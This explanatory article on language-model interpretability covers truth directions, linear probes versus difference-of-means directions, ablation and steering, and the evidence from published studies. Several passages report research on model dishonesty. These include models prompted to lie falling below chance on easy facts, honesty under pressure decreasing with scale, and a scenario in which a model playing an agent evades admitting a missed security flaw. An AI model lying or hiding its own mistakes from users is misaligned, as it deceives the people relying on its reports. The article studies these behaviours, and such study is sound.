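# Redundant encoding of truth in language models and what ablating one difference-of-means direction shows

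## Truth directions, ablation and the result to be explained

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers find one by running the model on hundreds or thousands of simple sentences that they already know to be true or false, recording the numbers it computes, and looking for an axis that separates the two groups. The separation can be close to perfect. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained classifiers on sentences that compare two numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and then applied them, without retraining, to sentences about what Spanish words mean. In the two larger of the three models they tested, the classifiers got more than 95% of these sentences right.

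A follow-up experiment is to delete the direction while the model runs, and then ask the model which sentences are true. If the model relied on the direction to decide, its answers should get worse. But they can come out almost unchanged, even when a simple classifier could use the direction to tell true sentences from false ones with almost no errors before the deletion. Several different facts about a model would produce this result, and telling them apart requires attention to what the experimenter deleted, where, and what the model's answers measure.

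### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96) and outputs a score for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has one vector that is carried from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Some of these additions come from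 attention heads, which move information from the residual stream at one token position to the residual stream at another, so the vector at the end of a sentence can hold information about the whole sentence.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that its individual coordinates have no special status. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. This is one reason interpretability researchers look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of coordinates, rather than a single "truth neuron".

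A truth direction is also computed from vectors at a particular layer and token position. A model with 40 layers produces 480 residual stream vectors for a 12-token sentence, one for each token after each layer, and truth may be easy to read from some of them and absent from others. For Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark took their vectors from layer 15 at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. They had first swapped activations between runs of the model on different sentences, and the results suggested that information about the full statement collects there.

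### What a linear probe does

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The researcher leaves the model itself frozen, records the activation h for each labelled statement, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here w·h is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual fitting method is logistic regression, and the fitted w is the probe direction. A cruder recipe takes the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, which gives the difference-of-means direction. The two need not point the same way.

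If a probe beats chance on statements it did not see in training, truth is linearly readable from the activations at that layer and position. This means an outside classifier can extract it, but no level of probe accuracy can show whether any later part of the model extracts the same thing.

"Truth" also has a narrow meaning in this work. Marks and Tegmark limit it to the factuality of plain declarative sentences, excluding correct answers to questions, insincere opinions, and obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly. They concede that their sentences cannot separate truth from similar properties, such as being commonly believed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes truth as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. A truth direction is thus whatever direction separates the sentences labelled true from those labelled false, which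 is somewhat less than the name suggests.

### Deleting a direction and adding one

Directional ablation means projecting a direction out of the activations while the model runs. Let r be a vector of length 1 that points along the truth direction. The experimenter replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of h that lies along r, and the formula subtracts that part from h.

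Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a true statement produces the activation h = (2, 1). Then h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The part of h along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After ablation, the activation for every statement, true or false, has a dot product of zero with r, so a probe that uses r as its weight vector gives every statement the same score.

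Ablating r leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. In a two-dimensional space, one dimension is unchanged. Pythia-410M, one of the small pretrained models examined in *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), has a residual stream with 1,024 dimensions, so ablating a single direction leaves 1,023 unchanged.

Steering is a different intervention, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of r to the activation or subtracts one. Subtracting 4r from the same h = (2, 1) gives (−0.4, −2.2), whose reading along r is −2. Along this axis, the true statement now looks like a false one. Marks and Tegmark tested both adding and subtracting. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as the probe scores them, and then checked whether the model began to label false statements as true. Steering gives the model a wrong reading, while ablation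 gives it the same reading for every sentence, so a model could respond strongly to steering and hardly at all to ablation.

The formula does not specify the layers or tokens at which to apply it, so experimenters may report that they "ablated the truth direction" whether they did so at a single layer and token or at every layer and token.

### What a model represents, what it says, and what is so

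A language model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, when playing Aristotle, assert the opposite. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use this example to ask whether the role changes only the output or also what the model represents as true. The question makes sense only if a model can say something it doesn't represent as true. Much of the confusion about truth directions comes from treating what a model says and what it represents as true as the same thing, or from confusing either with what is actually true.

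Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, give the cleanest definitions. Let B be what the model believes about some proposition, S what it states, and T the fact of the matter. Accuracy compares B with T. Honesty compares S with B. There is also a comparison of S with T, and for this Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, follow earlier work in using the word truthfulness: a truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, whereas an honest one avoids asserting what it does not "believe". For the false sentence "Chicago is in Canada", the possible combinations are these:

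| Model represents the sentence as | Model says it is | Accurate | Honest | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | yes | yes | yes |
| false | true | yes | no | no |
| true | true | no | yes | no |
| true | false | no | no | yes, by luck |

Among 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty under pressure to lie fell (−0.60). They defined a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. Probe research tries to read beliefs from activations instead. The two methods could disagree about a given model, and "what the model represents as true" means what a study's chosen method identifies as the model's belief. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intent to make the listener believe the statement, so a model playing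 Aristotle can say what it does not represent as true without lying.

Honesty is hard to measure after an ablation because the ablation disables the probe used to read what the model represents. Experimenters can instead use statements so easy that the model can almost certainly classify them correctly, and count correct answers as honest ones. Campbell and colleagues built such a set for LLaMA-2-70b-chat by keeping only statements that a much smaller model classified correctly with a probability above 0.85. The large model could exceed 95% accuracy when prompted to be honest, and often fell below 5% under the best prompts to lie. A model cannot score that far below chance without first identifying the right answers.

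By the same reasoning, successfully deleting truth should move accuracy towards 50%, lowering it for the honest model and raising it for the lying model. A fall from 95% to 5% would instead mean that the model still had access to the truth value and had started to invert it.

Ablating a truth direction tests whether honest behaviour, the agreement between the model's stated answer and what it represents as true, depends on this one direction at the layers and tokens where the experimenter removed it, and on the task the experimenter chose. It does not test whether the model represents truth at all, which the experimenter already examined with the probe, or whether what the model represents as true is correct.

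### Necessity and sufficiency

A representation is sufficient for a behaviour if changing the representation is enough to change the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Steering and copying activations from one run of a model into another both provide evidence about sufficiency. Campbell and colleagues copied the outputs of the attention heads in layers 19 to 23 from an honestly prompted run into a lying one, and the lying model's rate of correct answers rose from 2% to 63%. This result supports calling those layers sufficient for much of the change, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered honestly without them.

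Researchers usually ablate a direction to test whether a behaviour depends on it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests a single direction for both sufficiency and necessity, using a type of response that it calls a derail. In the sufficiency test, pushing the activations along the direction produced derails. In the necessity test, ablating the direction cut derails from 21 of 50 completions to 9 in one split of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Deleting any direction might disturb a model somewhat, but ablating a random one left 19 and 23 derails, so this control had almost no effect. Some derails survived when the original direction was ablated, and the paper concludes that it carries most but not all of the behaviour.

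Sufficiency does not imply necessity. If a lamp can run on either of two batteries wired in parallel, removing one tells us little about whether the lamp needs electricity. In these experiments, "necessary" could also refer to either the direction or the information it carries. Jiang separates the two: deleting one direction shows whether the model is fragile to the loss of that coordinate, whereas testing necessity requires making the information itself unavailable and checking whether the model can still do the task.

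In 2024, work on other behaviours made single-direction ablation a common test of what a model relies on. Jiang now describes it as "a default step in probing pipelines" and says researchers usually take a large drop in performance as evidence that the computation depends on what the probe found, and a drop near zero as evidence that it does not. The second outcome, in which ablation does not detectably change the measured behaviour, is called an ablation null. There are three main ways to interpret an ablation null for truth directions and honest answers.

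- One direction does carry truth and the model does use it, but the intervention failed, because the experimenter estimated the direction badly or removed it in the wrong place.
- The model encodes truth redundantly, so that the same information is recoverable from more than one direction, token position or layer and the answer can draw on what remains; Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, argue for a multi-dimensional encoding of this general kind.
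- The answer never depended on the direction, which tracks truth without feeding into what the model says, as Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, contends for models playing a European scholar of the year 1500.

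## How a difference-of-means direction is estimated and how it differs from a probe direction

A model may keep answering honestly after an ablation because the experimenter removed the wrong direction. The difference-of-means direction and the probe direction can differ by tens of degrees, even though both are estimated from the same labelled activations. The angle between them depends on how the activations vary for reasons unrelated to truth.

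### From paired statements to a direction

The experimenter begins with pairs of statements that are alike except in truth. Marks and Tegmark took a list of cities with more than 500,000 people and wrote two sentences for each, one naming the right country and one naming a wrong country ("The city of Baghdad is in China"). They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country was the right answer. China has many large cities, so if they had drawn wrong countries evenly, most sentences ending in "China" would have been true, and the word alone would have predicted the truth label.

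The next choice is which token to take the activations from. The model has to process the whole statement before it can represent whether the statement is true, which rules out every token before the last word. At the last word, Marks and Tegmark found that the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word, with sentences ending in "China" clustering together whether true or false. They used the closing punctuation mark instead because it is the same in every sentence. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) instead averaged the activations over all the tokens of a statement.

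The choice of layer matters just as much. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark compared how true and false statements separate for plain statements about cities and for their negations ("The city of Paris is not in France"). The two directions of separation were opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. A direction estimated from plain statements in an early layer would therefore score false negated statements as truer than true ones. Ying and colleagues tried every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 33 because probes there transferred best between kinds of statement. This is a sensible way to find a layer where truth is easy to read, but the model may use that information at a different layer.

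With the activations in hand, the estimate is simple arithmetic. If μ(true) and μ(false) are the average activations of the two classes, then

d = μ(true) − μ(false)

Suppose the residual stream had two coordinates and the experimenter recorded these activations:

| City | True statement | False statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, −1) |
| Tokyo | (9, 1) | (7, 0) | (2, 1) |

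The class means are (7, 1.5) and (5, 1.5), so d = (2, 0). Averaging the two differences in the last column always gives the same result. Changing the city moves the first coordinate by 4, twice as much as changing the truth value does, but each city appears once in each class, so its effect cancels. Using only the true Tokyo sentence and the false Paris sentence would give (6, −2), which is mostly a difference between cities.

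The last step is to set the length. Ablation needs a vector of length 1, so the experimenter divides d by its length. For steering, the original length is useful, because adding d to the activations of false statements moves their mean to the mean for true statements. A probe's weight vector has no such natural length. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steer models towards honesty with a probe direction and set its length to the gap between the class means along it.

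### What else gets into the difference

The difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the true and the false statements. Suppose that truth shifts the activation by a vector v, and that some other property f, such as how probable the text is, adds f times another vector u. Then

d = v + (average f on true statements − average f on false statements) × u

plus sampling error. The unwanted term depends on how unbalanced f is between the classes and on how strongly the model represents it. Collecting more statements of the same kind does nothing to shrink it.

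A direction that appears to track truth may instead track text probability. Among plain city statements, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between being true and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For Spanish translations it was 0.95. For negated statements the correlation was negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations, because "France" is a likely completion of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false. They also built a control set of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on this set did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some of the sets where probability and truth diverge. Probability can therefore be mistaken for truth on a badly chosen test set, although the model also represents something more than probability.

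One remedy is to pool statements with their negations. With equal numbers of each, the pooled d is the average of the d from each set. If f differs between the classes by 0.8 in one set and by −0.6 in the other, the pooled difference is only 0.1. This helps only if the truth direction is the same in both sets, which holds in later layers of LLaMA-2-13B but not in early ones. Ying and colleagues addressed a related problem, that the word "not" can give away the label, by making false statements in several ways. Some insert a negation, some change a quantity ("Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes"), and some substitute a wrong fact.

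Directions for honesty are harder to isolate than directions for factual truth. Herbster and colleagues had a model play an agent that had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and had to report on it to an affected user. The honest and dishonest prompts differ only in their last instruction, which tells the model either to admit the mistake or to evade the question. Although the prompts are carefully matched, the activations could still reflect the difference in instructions as well as any difference between honest and dishonest answers.

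A classifier trained on the same statements has the same weakness, since a property that predicts the label helps it to classify. The two methods differ in how they treat properties that have the same average in both classes. These properties do not contribute to d, apart from sampling error, but they can have a large effect on the classifier.

### How large the sampling error is

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. It records how much each coordinate varies from statement to statement, and how the coordinates vary together. If each class holds n independently drawn statements, the estimated d differs from the d that unlimited data would give by a random error with covariance 2Σ/n. The expected squared length of this error is 2/n times the total variance, summed over all coordinates, and the cosine between the estimate and the true d is roughly

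|d| / √(|d|² + 2 × total variance / n)

If a residual stream has 1,024 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and the true d has length 4, the cosine between the estimate and d is about 0.66 with 100 statements per class, 0.94 with 1,000, and 0.99 with 10,000. Accuracy is a lenient test of the estimate. The estimate from 100 statements per class is nearly 50 degrees off but would still classify about 91% of new statements correctly, compared with 98% for the exact d. If the model represented no difference between the classes, an estimate from 100 statements per class would still have a length of about 4.5. Because the calculation always produces some direction, researchers have to check it on statements they did not use to compute it.

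Variance in real activations is spread much less evenly than this. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data has an effective dimension below 100 out of 8,192, meaning that fewer than 100 directions carry nearly all the variance. Because the error's covariance is proportional to Σ, most of the error falls in those few directions, along which topic and wording vary most.

Pairing reduces the error. If the activations for the two statements in a pair have a correlation of 0.8 in every coordinate, the error variance falls to a fifth, so 100 pairs give the same error as 500 unpaired statements per class. Repetition increases the error, because a thousand sentences built from one template and a few dozen countries are not a thousand independent draws. Published sample sizes differ widely. Herbster and colleagues used 50 training scenarios, while Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating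 Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, estimated a direction for refusing harmful requests from 520 pairs. A researcher can measure the error directly by computing d on each half of the data and comparing the results.

### Where the best linear classifier points

Suppose now that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means but the same covariance Σ, and that true and false statements are equally common. For an activation h, the log odds that it came from a true statement are the logarithm of one Gaussian density minus the logarithm of the other. Each contains a term that is quadratic in h. Because both classes share Σ, these terms are identical and cancel, leaving

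log odds = (Σ⁻¹d)·h + b

where b is a constant. This is exactly the form of a logistic probe, with weight vector w = Σ⁻¹d. No classifier of any kind can do better on such data, and Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression arrives at this direction given unlimited data.

The two directions therefore agree only if multiplying d by Σ⁻¹ does not change its direction. That happens when the activations vary equally in every direction. It also happens when d is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that within each class, variation along d is uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it. Training a language model guarantees neither condition.

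A small example shows how far apart the directions can be. Let activations have two coordinates, each with variance 1 within each class, and let the correlation between them be 0.9. Let d = (1, 0), so that truth shifts the first coordinate by 1 and has no effect on the second. Then

Σ⁻¹d = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

and the best classifier points along (1, −0.9). The cosine between this vector and d is 1/√1.81, or 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees.

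The classifier puts a large weight on the second coordinate, which carries no information about truth, because it carries information about the noise in the first. If the second coordinate is unusually high, the first is probably high too, whatever the truth value, so subtracting 0.9 times the second removes most of this shared variation. This reduces the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the class means at 1. With the threshold halfway between the class means, accuracy is the normal distribution function evaluated at half the gap divided by the standard deviation, which gives about 69% along d and 87% along the classifier.

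Real data depart from these assumptions. If true and false statements have different covariances, the best boundary is curved, so neither direction can define it. If a plane can separate the training statements perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights converges to the plane with the widest margin, whose position depends only on the statements closest to it. Marks and Tegmark cite this as a reason to prefer the difference of means for finding the direction along which the model represents truth. If there are more coordinates than statements, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so a researcher has to add something to it, typically a multiple of the identity matrix. The larger the multiple, the closer the classifier's direction is to that of d.

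### Patterns and filters

Neuroimaging researchers met this problem before interpretability researchers did, when they wanted to use the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings to locate signals. In 2014, Haufe and co-workers pointed out that a sensor can receive a large weight because it helps cancel noise, even if it picks up none of the signal. They distinguished a filter, the combination of measurements that best recovers a signal, from a pattern, which is how the signal appears in the measurements.

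Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply the distinction between patterns and filters to neural network activations. They treat the difference of means as the pattern, because it is how activations move when the concept changes, and the weight vector of a linear probe as the filter. The difference of means recovers the pattern only if the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate it. Paired statements are meant to provide this balance.

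The pattern is proportional to Σ times the filter, so each can be computed from the other. In the example, multiplying (1, −0.9) by Σ gives (0.19, 0), which points along d. A researcher with a trained probe and the covariance of the activations can recover the difference-of-means direction without using the labels again, provided the probe is close to the ideal one.

Fel and colleagues also describe what each direction maximises. The filter maximises predictivity, meaning the squared correlation between the score along a direction and the true/false label. The difference of means maximises predictivity multiplied by the variance of the activations along the direction. For the two-coordinate example the figures are these:

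| | Along d | Along the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 87% |
| Predictivity | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Variance of all activations, per unit length | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Predictivity × variance | 0.25 | 0.14 |

So the classifier reads truth much better, but along a direction in which the activations move only a little.

Changing the weight on variance moves the direction gradually from the filter, through the difference of means, to the direction of greatest overall variance. Fel and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that distinguished land birds from water birds. In the training images the background always matched the type of bird, and they penalised the classifier for relying on a direction that represented the background. With the pure filter, accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it classified worst was about 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose quickly as they gave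 variance more weight, then stayed roughly level from the weight that gives the difference of means to about twice that weight. This is good evidence that a filter can miss the coordinates a network uses, but it concerns backgrounds in photographs, and truth in a language model may not follow the same curve.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two directions in image models, using concepts they had added to the images, such as a date stamped onto some photographs of skin lesions. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the pattern lay closer to the true concept direction, and the filter, as the algebra predicts, separated the images better. They obtained the true direction from pairs of images with and without the concept, which resembles computing a difference of means, so the comparison of closeness somewhat favored the pattern.

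### How closely the two agree in language models

Herbster and colleagues report the cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers. For honesty, the mean was 0.94 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.80 in Qwen3.6-27B, which correspond to angles of about 20 and 37 degrees. For compassion, where the contrast was between compassionate and dismissive replies to distressed users, the means were 0.99 and 0.98.

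Their explanation is that honest and dishonest activations overlap more in Qwen, so that logistic regression turns away from the difference of means in order to classify the difficult cases. The equation for a trained probe bears this out. Logistic regression with the usual penalty minimises half the squared length of w plus a constant C times the total classification loss. At the minimum,

w = C × the sum over all statements of (y − p)h

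where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and p is the probability of "true" that the probe assigns. True statements enter with weight 1 − p and false ones with weight −p, and the offset adjusts until the two sets of weights have the same total size. A probe direction is thus also a difference between two means, but they are weighted means, in which the statements that the probe classifies least confidently count most. If C is very small, every p stays near one half, the weights are equal and the probe direction coincides with d. As C grows, the hard cases take over.

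This makes high cosines less informative than they look. With 50 scenarios and 8,192 coordinates, many planes can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, and the penalty largely determines which one is chosen. Some of the agreement that Herbster and colleagues measured may therefore come from their setting of C = 1.0 rather than from the shape of the activations. Both directions also come from the same 50 scenarios, so they share most of their sampling error and could agree closely while both being some distance from the direction that more data would give.

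Herbster and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be the better choice when the classes overlap, because it optimises the direction for separating them. This is a good reason to use a probe to decide which tokens are dishonest, as two of their steering methods do. It is a weaker reason to push activations along the probe direction, because a direction that separates the classes well may not be the one along which activations move when a model becomes more honest.

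### Why the raw cosine misleads

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every direction in activation space equally. But if activations hardly vary along some direction, a probe's weight there barely affects its scores and can be nearly arbitrary. In a space of 8,192 dimensions with an effective dimension below 100, two probes may therefore give nearly identical scores to every statement and still have a cosine near zero.

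Ying and colleagues use a covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, to correct for this. With S as the covariance of all the test activations, true and false together, the similarity of two weight vectors is

(w₁·Sw₂) / √((w₁·Sw₁)(w₂·Sw₂))

This is simply the correlation between the scores that the two vectors give to the same statements.

Weighting the cosine by the covariance can lower it or raise it. In the two-coordinate example, d and the classifier have a raw cosine of 0.74, but their covariance-weighted cosine, which is the correlation between their scores as probes, is only 0.59. The opposite can happen if we add a third coordinate that is unrelated to the other two and has a standard deviation of 0.01. The classifiers (1, −0.9, 0) and (1, −0.9, 5) then have a raw cosine of 0.26 but a covariance-weighted cosine of 0.997, so no experiment that only compared their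 scores could easily tell them apart.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, and tested each probe on the other kinds. They measured transfer by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. A probe trained to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model switches its answer to match a user's, reached only 0.60 on definitions. The raw cosine between probe directions was near zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. Across all pairs, it predicted transfer with an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.98 for the covariance-weighted cosine.

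The R² of 0.98 mostly follows from how the measure is defined, not from an empirical law about truth. A probe that correlates strongly with one that already classifies the test statements well will also classify them well. Ying and colleagues found the same relation in simulated data from five distributions, where R² was at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the raw cosine. A low raw cosine between two truth probes is therefore poor evidence that the model has two separate representations of truth.

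The right weighting for a cosine between two directions depends on whether they are filters, such as probe weights, or patterns, such as differences of means. For probe weights, one multiplies by the covariance of the activations, and for differences of means, by its inverse. Multiplying by the inverse amounts to whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that activations vary equally in every direction. The two methods give the same number if each probe is the ideal classifier for its own difference of means under a common covariance. Zhu and colleagues work with differences of means, so they report a whitened cosine. Between their directions for reasoning and for safety, it averaged about 0.13 in absolute value and was consistently negative in the middle and deep layers.

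### Probes trained on standardised features

Many researchers standardise activations before they train a probe, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the probe easier to fit and stops a few coordinates with large values from dominating the regularisation penalty. It also changes the direction the probe learns.

If a coordinate has standard deviation s, a weight of a on its standardised version has the same effect as a weight of a/s on the original. Converting a probe back to the original space therefore divides each weight by s, which gives very large weights to coordinates that hardly vary. Suppose two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 within each class, and truth shifts each by one standard deviation. The difference of means, d, is (10, 0.1), almost entirely along the first coordinate. After standardisation, the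 two coordinates separate the classes equally well, so the probe weights them (1, 1). In the original space, these weights become (0.1, 10), almost entirely along the second coordinate. The cosine between this direction and d is 0.02, and the variance along it is about 0.02% of the total.

This probe classifies 76% of statements correctly, against 69% for d, because it uses both coordinates. But it is a mistake to treat (0.1, 10), normalised to length 1, as the direction in which the model represents truth. Activations have a standard deviation of about 0.14 along that vector, compared with 10 along the first coordinate, so ablating it barely changes them. The model could then still behave honestly just because the ablation did almost nothing. Measuring the variance of the activations along the ablated direction is a quick way to check for this.

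To convert a probe's weights from standardised activations back to the original space, the researcher divides each entry by s. A difference of means is multiplied by s instead, which gives exactly the original d. Pahde and colleagues point out that rescaling does not affect the pattern in this sense. In one of their toy examples, they multiplied the coordinate that carried the concept by 1,000. The classifier's weight on it shrank in proportion, and the classifier's direction turned towards the coordinate that carried only noise. In their image models, scaling the features brought the classifier's direction closer to the true direction, though never as close as the pattern.

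A probe trained on raw activations can also rely on coordinates with little variance, because unpenalised logistic regression in principle gives the same classifier with or without standardisation. Under a penalty, standardising makes this more likely, because low-variance coordinates no longer need larger weights, which are penalised more, to have the same effect on the output.

### Reading, steering and removal

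The probe direction is better for reading truth from new statements like those in the training set, because it uses Σ to cancel irrelevant variation. Its advantage is less certain for other kinds of statements, where that variation may have a different covariance. Marks and Tegmark applied the Σ⁻¹ correction only when the test statements came from the same set as the training statements, and used plain d otherwise. In their two larger models, plain d transferred about as well as logistic regression, but in the smallest it did worse. Ying and colleagues compared how well difference of means, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis transferred in Llama-3.3-70B, and chose logistic regression.

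Algebraically, d is a better direction for steering than the probe's weight vector. If a later layer uses a linear combination of coordinates, adding d changes that combination by as much as a real change from false to true would on average. Adding the probe's weight vector also changes coordinates that don't depend on truth, such as the second one in the correlated example. Of the shifts that raise the ideal probe's score by a given amount, the one along d is the least unusual relative to the ordinary variation in activations. The causal tests by Marks and Tegmark mostly support using d.

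Fel and colleagues also argue for using the difference of means for removal, because linear probes depend on the gap between the class means, and d is that gap. This makes the quality of the estimate more important. Ablating a d computed from plain city statements also deletes part of whatever represents text probability, so if the model's answers then get worse, the cause could be the loss of information about either truth or text probability.

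## The view that one direction carries truth and the model uses it

If a model judges truth by reading one direction, removing that direction should make honest behaviour fail. Someone who holds this view must conclude that an ablation experiment that finds no effect went wrong. They have some grounds for this, because there is independent evidence for the direction. The direction separates true from false statements on unrelated subjects, and pushing activations along it changes which statements the model calls true. Much of this evidence goes back to *The Geometry of Truth*, which Marks and Tegmark first posted in 2023. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which are now old. Later researchers have confirmed some of their findings on newer models and found limits to others.

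### Datasets, transfer and location

Besides the city sentences, Marks and Tegmark wrote translations of Spanish words, negated versions of the cities and translations, 1,980 sentences of the form "x is larger than y", and another 1,980 with "smaller". A further 3,000 sentences join two city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" sentences, each half was true about 71% of the time, independently of the other, so the whole sentence was true half the time. They also adapted three rougher sets from earlier research, the largest with 31,960 claims. Some sentences in these sets are hard to label as true or false, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

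They trained probes on one or two sets and tested them on all the others. Adding negated cities to the training data helped mainly with negated translations, as expected, since the training data now included the word "not". More interestingly, adding "smaller than" to "larger than" raised average accuracy on the other sets, most of which have nothing to do with numbers. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences separated into true and false along opposite directions, whereas in the 70B model they shared one. The claim that truth has a single direction therefore applies only to sufficiently capable models.

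Asking the models directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, was "a surprisingly weak baseline". This is some evidence against the view that the model uses the direction, because a model that made full use of it should label statements about as well as the probe does.

To find where the model holds information about whether a statement is true, Marks and Tegmark gave it two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the last statement true, and saved every residual stream vector from that run. Then they ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the vector at one token and one layer with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how much the log probability of "TRUE" rose relative to "FALSE".

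The replacements that affected the model's answer fell into three groups. Vectors over the city name probably identify the city. Vectors at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, since the model's output matrix turns them into words such as "true". A third group lay between these, over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark proposed that these vectors encode the statement's truth value. The 7B and 13B models showed this middle group for both cities and translations, but the 70B model showed it only for cities.

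### Making a model treat false statements as true

The main experiment adds a truth direction to the vectors in the middle group and checks whether the model changes its answer. The prompt contains two labelled Spanish translations, then a new translation and the words "This statement is:". Let P be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) of adding the direction to false statements is

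NIE = (P on false statements, shifted − P on false statements) / (P on true statements − P on false statements)

If P is −0.8 on false statements, 0.8 on true ones, and 0.4 on false ones after the shift, the NIE is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An NIE of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does real ones. The reverse experiment subtracts the direction from true statements. Marks and Tegmark obtained these values, always on Spanish translations:

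| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
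| Larger than | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

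A direction computed only from sentences about cities can make a model accept wrong Spanish translations. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, because it is hard to explain if the direction only tracks something about cities.

The difference of means outperforms logistic regression by a wide margin in the 13B model and by much less in the 70B model. Some of the margin comes from the scaling, which sets each vector's length so that adding it shifts its own probe's score by the gap between the class means. This gives d itself for the difference of means, and a vector of length |d| cos φ for a probe direction at an angle φ to d. The component of that vector along d is |d| cos² φ. If the effect on the model's output were proportional to the component along d and depended on nothing else, the probe direction would have cos² φ times the effect of d. That factor is 0.55 at the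 42 degrees of the earlier two-coordinate example. An angle of about 66 degrees would be enough to explain an effect of 0.13 against 0.77.

Two results in the table complicate this view. Adding "smaller than" sentences made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations but cut the 13B effect from 0.71 to 0.26, so accuracy is a poor guide to causal effect. A direction from likely and unlikely non-factual text also had an effect of 0.70, although probes trained on that text classify truth badly. For Spanish translations, truth and likelihood are almost perfectly correlated, so the shift may work partly by making the statement look likely. Marks and Tegmark do not explain this.

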